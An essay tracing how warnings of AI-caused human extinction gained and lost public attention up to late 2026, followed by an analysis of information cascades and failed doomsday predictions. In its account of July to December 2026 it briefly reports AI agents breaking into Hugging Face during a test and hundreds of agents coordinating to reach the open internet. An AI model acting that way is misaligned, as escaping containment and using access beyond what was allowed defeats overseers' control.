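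AI safety became more respectable partly by leaving out extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote, turned philosophers' worries into five engineering problems, including how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects and how to stop it from exploiting loopholes in its reward system. A researcher could spend a career on either problem without telling colleagues that humanity might go extinct. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* stated that no known technical research agenda explicitly discussed the risk to humanity's existence at length.

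That seems to reflect an injunctive norm against mentioning extinction, but more broadly, according to the same report, computer scientists weren't in the habit of writing about the possible harms of any new technology. Engineers may also have preferred problems they could test. A year later, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent" field without a conference of its own. But by then, workshops on it were a regular part of the big AI conferences, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had endorsed the field.

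Newspaper readers had already been reading about the idea for years. A study of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

### One letter and one sentence

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says more than 30,000 experts signed, but the public could also sign online, so many signatories were probably not experts.

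In May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who shared the worry could have declined to sign the March letter because they opposed a pause. The May statement proposed no policy, so executives could sign it and continue training models.

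That made the statement a weak commitment, but it was well suited to changing a norm. Hundreds of people signed at the same time, so nobody had to be the first to speak, which is the obstacle in Granovetter's model. Politicians who brought up extinction could then point to the list of signatories. *AI going rogue?*, a critical review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, soon repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024, Bengio became chair of a group working on the Commission's code of practice for AI.

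### Money and access

Critics attribute much of this rise to money. Ahmed and colleagues point to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruism and related causes through his FTX Future Fund. Many of the organisations, media projects and individuals it funded extended the movement's influence on how outsiders think about AI. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, another major funder, was helping to pay the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices.

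Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors' introduction to a collection of papers, argues that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

Money surely helped, but the dates don't suggest that it triggered the change in 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its fund dissolved, both before the claim reached the front pages. ChatGPT came out the same month and is a likelier trigger. Still, grants take time to have an effect, and earlier funding may have supported the people who had a letter and a statement ready when the public became interested. Funding is a worse explanation for the lull that followed, unless the money ran out too. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community as "still going strong" after FTX collapsed.

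### The lull and the book

According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, after 2023 people began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. Some politicians became openly impatient with the subject. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says that for most of the previous two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument, while most of the attention had gone to how AI might help or harm the economy.

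Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and despite its blunt title, the book became a bestseller. A plain statement and wide publicity were apparently not enough to change the claim's standing that autumn. When Soares appeared on the Centre's podcast in March 2026, the episode was about why people had stopped talking about the subject. The book may have had a slower effect, by giving politicians and journalists something to cite a year later, but nobody seems to have tested this.

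People were talking about extinction less, but they still thought it possible. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. In 2023, 44% had told YouGov that extinction was likely. YouGov worded the two extinction questions differently, so the rise may not be real, but the results show no sign of a fall.

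Eleven months before the surge in public warnings, 53% of respondents already gave the answer that the warnings were meant to produce. Other pollsters asked different questions and found much lower figures, so this result doesn't show how many people firmly believed it. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the events of 2026 introduced Americans to the idea.

### July to December 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in late July, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. In August, OpenAI and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. In early September, OpenAI began releasing a new model, Astra,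 and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the age of artificial general intelligence might be starting.

On Tuesday 8 September, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both men said current models could not cause extinction.

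The next day, the news reached BroBible, a men's lifestyle site. *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (Italiano, 2026) got the day of the resignation wrong but reported the warning about extinction. Later that week, Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* put the post's total at 164.8 million views. One person can view a post several times, and many who saw it will have scrolled past. But the Tom's Guide writer's mother had texted her to ask why a researcher would say such a thing.

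That Saturday, 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Insider.gr reports that Altman had also told his staff he was open to slowing down. President Trump was not open to it, and by 14 September he had rejected guardrails for AI. Axios reported his view under the headline "Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs".

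On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they also wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The midterm elections were six weeks away, and Sanders told candidates to start talking about the subject immediately, according to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

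On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump had dismissed guardrails two weeks earlier, and he still favoured letting the industry police itself. His signature is therefore better evidence that AI safety had become important enough for a public White House signing than that he had come to fear extinction.

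The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Voters also decided on roughly 45 local measures about data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, warns against reading these votes as opposition to AI research, because people were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democrats' agenda from their first day in control. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the two bills would require developers to stop training the most advanced systems until a new department had staff and safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill had got past the committee stage.

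That month Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, also warned that people could lose control of AI within three years and that many might die. Inc. Russia reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He stressed that these were personal estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This contrasts sharply with the joke about Mars, though a researcher could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still think extinction far-fetched.

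On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for a legal limit on how fast AI could improve itself. The same day, Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports both statements, along with Sanders's speech of 2 December calling AI a national emergency. Phillips also notes that the day before the speech, Jeff Bezos presented a large new Amazon model for anyone to download.

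By then, some of the sharpest criticism of Amodei came from people who thought he was asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports objections that his proposed law would still allow dangerous progress. A group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign cost at least a million dollars and was modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. According to AP, some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing a slowdown. Congress still had not agreed on which ideas should become law.

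### Shrugs and suspicion

Not everyone who heard the warnings took them seriously. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, published after Coxon resigned, is subtitled "Get in line". It lists nuclear weapons, floods, heatwaves and melting glaciers, and compares people to a smoker who knows what cigarettes do and lights another. Ng's joke treated the danger as too remote to bother with, while the editorial treated it as one more on a long list, which people could accept without doing anything about it.

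Other critics suspected that the warnings were advertising. On 10 September, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the subject had returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. His title quotes Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, and he found the phrase grimly funny because it is hard to think of anything similarly bad. In October, Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, also saw the warnings as advertising. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, holds that the AI industry imposed the story on everyone else.

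The companies do have that interest, but they also had it in 2024 and 2025, when they were raising enormous sums and talk of extinction was dying down, so it can't by itself explain the timing. The share sales may have strengthened it, and a leading company could profit from a law that slows its rivals, even if it has to accept a delay of its own. Advertising is a poor explanation in Coxon's case, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A determined sceptic could reply that he still owned shares in OpenAI, as NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports.

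Lennard (2026) objects instead, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign in their experiments that headlines about extinction distract people from existing harms, but they tested people in single sessions rather than over weeks of news.

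### Four explanations and the order of events

The claim may have become so prominent in September 2026 because the break-ins supplied evidence, people whom the public trusted spoke up, worried people stopped hiding their views, or the media paid more attention. More than one of these explanations may be true.

The break-ins happened first, so they could have been the cause. Agents that attack a real company are also better evidence than a thought experiment about paperclips. But Coxon resigned about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and most of the people in Engagious' message tests that summer hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have directly changed public opinion much at that point. It could have influenced people who were following closely, including employees and officials. Coxon called such events "warning shots" that made it easier to imagine American companies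 agreeing on a slower pace.

The timing best fits the explanation about trusted insiders, since the story spread within a day of Coxon's post. NDTV argues that his resignation was a stronger signal because he gave up money to leave the company known for being careful. Yet earlier warnings from insiders hadn't had a comparable effect. Researchers had left both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety, and executives had been blunt too. In 2025, Amodei said there was a one in four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly".

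Break-ins without a dramatic resignation got limited attention in August, as had resignations without break-ins in earlier years. When both happened within two months, the attention was enormous. Perhaps the break-ins made Coxon's fears sound less like science fiction, and his resignation gave journalists someone to interview about what the break-ins meant. But this explanation rests on only three observations, and OpenAI had begun releasing Astra days before he resigned, so people may have been reacting partly to what the newest AI could do.

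Coxon's account supports the idea that people who had kept quiet began to speak. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they were engaging in a mild form of what Kuran calls preference falsification. Hubinger and Marks then backed him in public, as we would expect if one person speaking out makes it easier for others to do the same. Marks added that the people closest to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they become more senior.

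However, the heads of the companies had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier, so the basic worry was already public. They may have been hiding how soon they expected the danger or how strongly they felt. Hubinger and Marks also work on safety, so their worry would hardly surprise colleagues. Old messages or anonymous staff surveys could show whether other employees already held the same views in private. Without them, the evidence is mainly Coxon's word, and there is even less evidence about whether people outside the companies had been keeping quiet.

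Media attention is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. The rush of coverage followed Coxon's post, so newspapers probably didn't start the September surge, but without them his warning would have reached far fewer people. After 8 September, coverage and new statements came so close together that each could have caused the other. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, possibly in response to the uproar, but its title echoes that of the employees' July letter, so he may have been working on it for weeks.

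Daily counts of how often newspapers and broadcasters mentioned extinction through AI in the weeks before Coxon resigned would help show whether the break-ins or the resignation did more to make AI catastrophe a mainstream worry. A rise in late August, after METR published its findings, would suggest the break-ins did more, while flat counts until 8 September would suggest the resignation did.

### Belief, speech and attention

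Suppose Ruth had answered the October 2025 poll and another a year later. She could have said "somewhat likely" each time, and the pollsters would have recorded no change. But in September 2026 somebody else at lunch might have brought up the researcher who quit, and she could have joined in without seeming strange. Even with her belief unchanged, she would have found the subject easier to mention and would have been less likely to forget it.

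The polls broadly fit that story. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. But opinion hardly moved in the short run, at least on the general question of whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The share who thought so was 39%, compared with 36% in August, and with a margin of error of three points, that rise could easily be chance. Ipsos' figures on whether AI could threaten humanity also changed little between August 2025 and October 2026.

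The average may hide a change among some people, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that possibility in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Concern among all Americans was no higher in June 2025 than in 2023, so much of the rise among liberals probably came later. It could have come at any time in the more than a year that followed, including the months before anyone had heard of Coxon.

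A rise of 19 points is too large to attribute to people feeling freer to speak, especially since they were answering a pollster and not a colleague. Liberals may have been persuaded by events, by politicians such as Sanders, or by their distrust of a president who sided with the industry. The worry was about equally common among liberals and conservatives in 2023, but by 2026 it was noticeably more common among liberals.

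## Whether social acceptance is evidence that a warning is true

Suppose Ruth reads that liberals have grown more concerned about AI ending humanity, and wonders whether she should be more concerned too. People who let others' views guide their own can give three reasons for doing so. Other people know things she doesn't. When many people judge the same question, their mistakes tend to cancel out. People have also predicted the end of the world for centuries, and those who ignored them were right.

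There are three objections to treating public opinion as evidence of whether a warning is true. People copy one another, so a thousand opinions may contain very little information. People who rely on the same source make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out. And nobody would have survived a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of past predictions can't include one that came true.

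### Information and copying

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, argue that humans and other animals evolved to learn from each other because others often have valuable information. Ruth does this when she picks a supplier that other firms use. This is informational rather than normative influence, because she could reasonably do it even if she had no wish to fit in.

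Social acceptance is weaker evidence that a warning is true when the people who accepted it were copying others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a simple model of this, in which an informational cascade begins when a person does best to follow those before her, regardless of her own information.

In a hypothetical case, a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and people announce one at a time whether they believe it. Each person has a hint that is right 70% of the time. They hear the earlier announcements but not other people's hints, and they care only about being right.

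Suppose the warning is true. The first person follows her hint, so she says "true" 70% of the time. The second person can work out her hint from what she said. If his hint agrees with hers, he says the same thing. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

The chance that both say "true" is 0.7 × 0.7 (both hints are right) plus 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 (his hint is wrong but the coin is right), or 59.5%. The chance that both say "false" is 0.3 × 0.3 plus 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 19.5%. They disagree in the remaining 21% of cases.

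If the first two people agree, the third should copy them even when her own hint points the other way. Her hint offsets the first person's, but the second person probably also had a hint that supported their answer, so she puts the chance that they are right at 57%. Her announcement reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth person faces the same choice and also copies, as does everyone after him. If the first two people disagree, their hints cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

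Each further pair of people therefore leaves 21% of the undecided groups undecided. The share of groups that settle on the wrong answer approaches 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 24.7%.

| People who have spoken | Settled on the right answer | Undecided | Settled on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 4.4% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.04% | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% | practically 0% | 24.7% |

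A thousand people who hear one another's answers are right only about five percentage points more often than one person alone, but they would almost always be right if they could see one another's hints. Agreement among all thousand is also weaker evidence than an outsider might expect, because the group is only about three times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one. Agreement between two people who judged privately would be better evidence, because they are more than five times as likely to agree on the right answer (49%) as on the wrong one (9%).

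The 25% figure depends on the model's assumptions. If people with evenly balanced evidence trusted their own hint instead of tossing a coin, the share who end up wrong would fall to about 16%. Similarly, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that overconfident people help everyone after them because their choices reveal what they know. People also learn more from one another when they can give more precise answers. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% conveys more than one who only signs a statement or refuses to.

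New evidence can break a cascade, no matter how many people have joined it. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens when hints are right 75% of the time and the public occasionally receives an extra hint. With no public hints, a group of 1,000 ends up right 81% of the time. With an average of one public hint, that rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%. They also describe a village in New Mexico where 60% of 84 growers had adopted a new kind of maize by 1947, two years after its introduction. By 1949 only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. For AI, published safety tests and reports of break-ins could serve as public hints, as long as people don't learn about them only from others' reactions.

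### Mistakes that many people share

The case for pooling judgments is strong when people judge independently. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 92% of the time. With 101 people, it is right more than 99.99% of the time.

People's estimates may not be independent even if nobody copies anyone else's answer, because they can share a source of error. Suppose 100 people privately estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Each estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points for reasons peculiar to that person, and all of them are off by another 10 in the same direction because everyone read the same misleading article. Averaging cuts the individual error from 20 points to 2, but the shared error stays at 10, no matter how many more readers of the article are included.

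People on both sides of the argument about AI may not have formed their views independently. Many who fear extinction learned about it from the same few books and forums, and many who dismiss it have seen the same chatbots make silly mistakes. Agreement between the public and experts may not be independent either, because the public heard about the danger from experts. If people share a mistake, they can't correct it by looking at how earlier superintelligences behaved, because there haven't been any.

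Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who rely on different sources and would be wrong for different reasons. Pollsters who ask what people believe about AI could also ask where they first heard it and whether they had formed a view before learning what others thought.

### The same discount for believers and sceptics

A young AI researcher in 2015 could have dismissed the catastrophic AI risk claim because nobody sensible believed it, and someone in late 2026 could have accepted it because most people seemed to. Under the model, both have reason for caution because the opinion they relied on may have come from a few influential people. Researchers may have ignored the claim because a few senior people laughed at it, and the public may have accepted it because a few prominent people took it seriously.

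Both kinds of agreement are still some evidence. Suppose the numbers in the model apply, and Ruth starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the claim is true. If she learns that a large group has settled on believing it, she should raise her estimate to about 25%. If the group has settled on rejecting it, she should lower her estimate to about 3.5%. Nobody knows how accurate people's private hints about AI are, so these figures only illustrate that she should give both kinds of agreement equal weight.

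Famous people can make a group's agreement even less informative. In the model, if everyone knows that the first speaker is slightly better informed than they are, they all copy her, and the group is right only as often as she is. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so junior judges spoke before they knew what their elders thought. An AI company that wants to know whether its staff fear a catastrophe should likewise ask the newest employees first, or survey everyone anonymously.

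Someone who breaks with the prevailing view usually provides better evidence than someone who joins it. Yoshua Bengio, for example, has described how hard it was for his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. His change of mind was therefore better evidence than the signature of someone who later joined hundreds of others on a statement Bengio had already signed. A safety researcher who publicly stopped believing in the danger, and lost friends over it, would deserve the same extra weight.

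### The record of failed doomsday predictions

In 2017, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave a short version of the argument from failed predictions in the Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He argued that there was plenty of time to build in safeguards, citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and the slow progress of AI. AI has since progressed much faster, but that doesn't affect his point about past predictions.

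Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that, since the First World War, people in the West have kept expecting some technology to destroy civilisation. They feared new weapons in general, then nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. The article accepts that each prediction must be judged on its own merits, but concludes from how many there were, and how similarly they spread, that people's appetite for such predictions far exceeds the number of real apocalypses. Even *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, concedes that everyone who has predicted the end times has so far been wrong.

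Scott Alexander objects on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people who cite past false alarms to dismiss a warning are choosing their examples. They cite needless worry about overpopulation, but could as easily cite too little worry about tobacco and leaded petrol. To draw a conclusion, they would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake when advocates of AI safety point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That is a single example, and people have also been right to dismiss other ideas, such as perpetual motion machines.

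Even if Shermer means only predictions of the end of the world, which have all failed, some failed only in part. In 1932, the politician Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers devastated cities, so anyone who had ignored him because earlier predictions had failed would have been badly prepared. Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Palladium lists replacing CFCs as a problem that industry solved, but industry did so after scientists had warned about damage to the ozone layer.

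Every past prediction of catastrophe could have failed even if the risk was worryingly high. If 100 predicted catastrophes each had a 1% chance of killing everyone, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them did. PauseAI points out that a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million. The record of failed predictions is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence from anyone who predicts the end of the world, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence they offer.

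### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some researchers think humanity's record of survival is worthless as evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, even if fatal catastrophes are frequent.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example in which there was a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in our past, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and 50 have one that humans survive. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so people who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If eruptions always killed everyone, no one would ever find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

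Ćirković and colleagues focused mainly on natural dangers such as asteroids. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies their argument to people who predict the end of the world. We can only observe their failed predictions, because no one would survive a correct one, so for all we know they may be very good at predicting it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. Suppose people have predicted ten disasters, and either each had a 50% chance of killing everyone or each had a 1% chance. In both cases, anyone still alive will remember ten failed predictions. But humanity would survive all ten disasters only about 0.1% of the time if each risk was 50%, and about 90% of the time if each was 1%. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 900 to 1.

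Life's long survival on Earth is evidence that events capable of ending it are rare, even though no one would be alive to report the opposite result. Thomas asks us to imagine a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. If she learned that life here had survived for billions of years, she would reasonably conclude that such events were rare. A human with the same records should conclude the same.

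Thomas's reply seems right, so sceptics can still cite their list of failed predictions. But for AI, the list mainly shows how unreliable people have been at predicting the end of the world. Our long survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but very weak evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

### Persuading people by telling them what others think

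Campaigners can use social influence deliberately. Someone could truthfully tell Ruth that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The figure suggests how her colleagues might respond, so it would help her decide whether to mention her worry at lunch. But a campaigner who offered it as proof that AI is dangerous would mislead her, since most of those Americans know no more about AI than she does.

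A report can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every figure it gives is accurate. A campaigner might not mention that only 27% of voters called extinction likely, or that 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A sceptic might report that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but not that more than half in another survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI. A fair test is whether the speaker would have reported the result if it had come out the other way. Groups that commission polls could meet this test by publishing their questions in advance and all the answers afterwards.

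Manufacturing a norm is worse, and the cascade model shows that one dishonest person might be enough to do it. Suppose a campaign secretly pays the first person to say that a false warning is true, and everyone else takes her answer as sincere. With hints that are right 70% of the time, the group believes the false warning about 74% of the time, compared with 25% without the payment. It would believe a true warning about 96% of the time, so its agreement is almost worthless as evidence. A company could manufacture reassurance just as easily by secretly paying a prominent sceptic to speak first.

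Approaching influential people first can be honest. Bikhchandani and colleagues recommend it in their 1992 paper to anyone who wants a village to adopt better sanitation. The approach is honest if the influential people have seen good evidence and say what they believe, and if listeners know about any payment or pressure.

Critics say some campaigners fail that standard. Palladium accuses activists, reporters and novelists of turning moderate forecasts of global warming into a baseless fear that the Earth would become uninhabitable. It also says the scientists behind the nuclear winter theory openly wanted to terrify world leaders. PauseAI reports that people who warn about AI are commonly accused of helping technology companies exaggerate the power of their products and of belonging to a cult.

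PauseAI answers that many of the scientists have nothing to gain, and that the companies said almost nothing about the risks until May 2023. It adds that people who worry about AI have no single leader, rituals or dogma. The point about the companies is weaker now that their executives warn of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares. The lack of a leader also proves little, because people in a cascade copy one another without direction.

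PauseAI's account of why people keep quiet is a better defence. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". If many researchers were hiding their fears, their apparent calm misled outsiders, and an honest survey would correct that impression. A survey would also correct a false impression if it revealed hidden doubts at an organisation where everyone professes to be afraid.

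PauseAI suggests that critics make their accusations out of fear and denial, which assumes that the danger is real. It also repeats the unsupported claim that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in disasters. PauseAI may not have meant to deceive anyone, but readers who trust the figure will form an unfounded belief about how most people behave.
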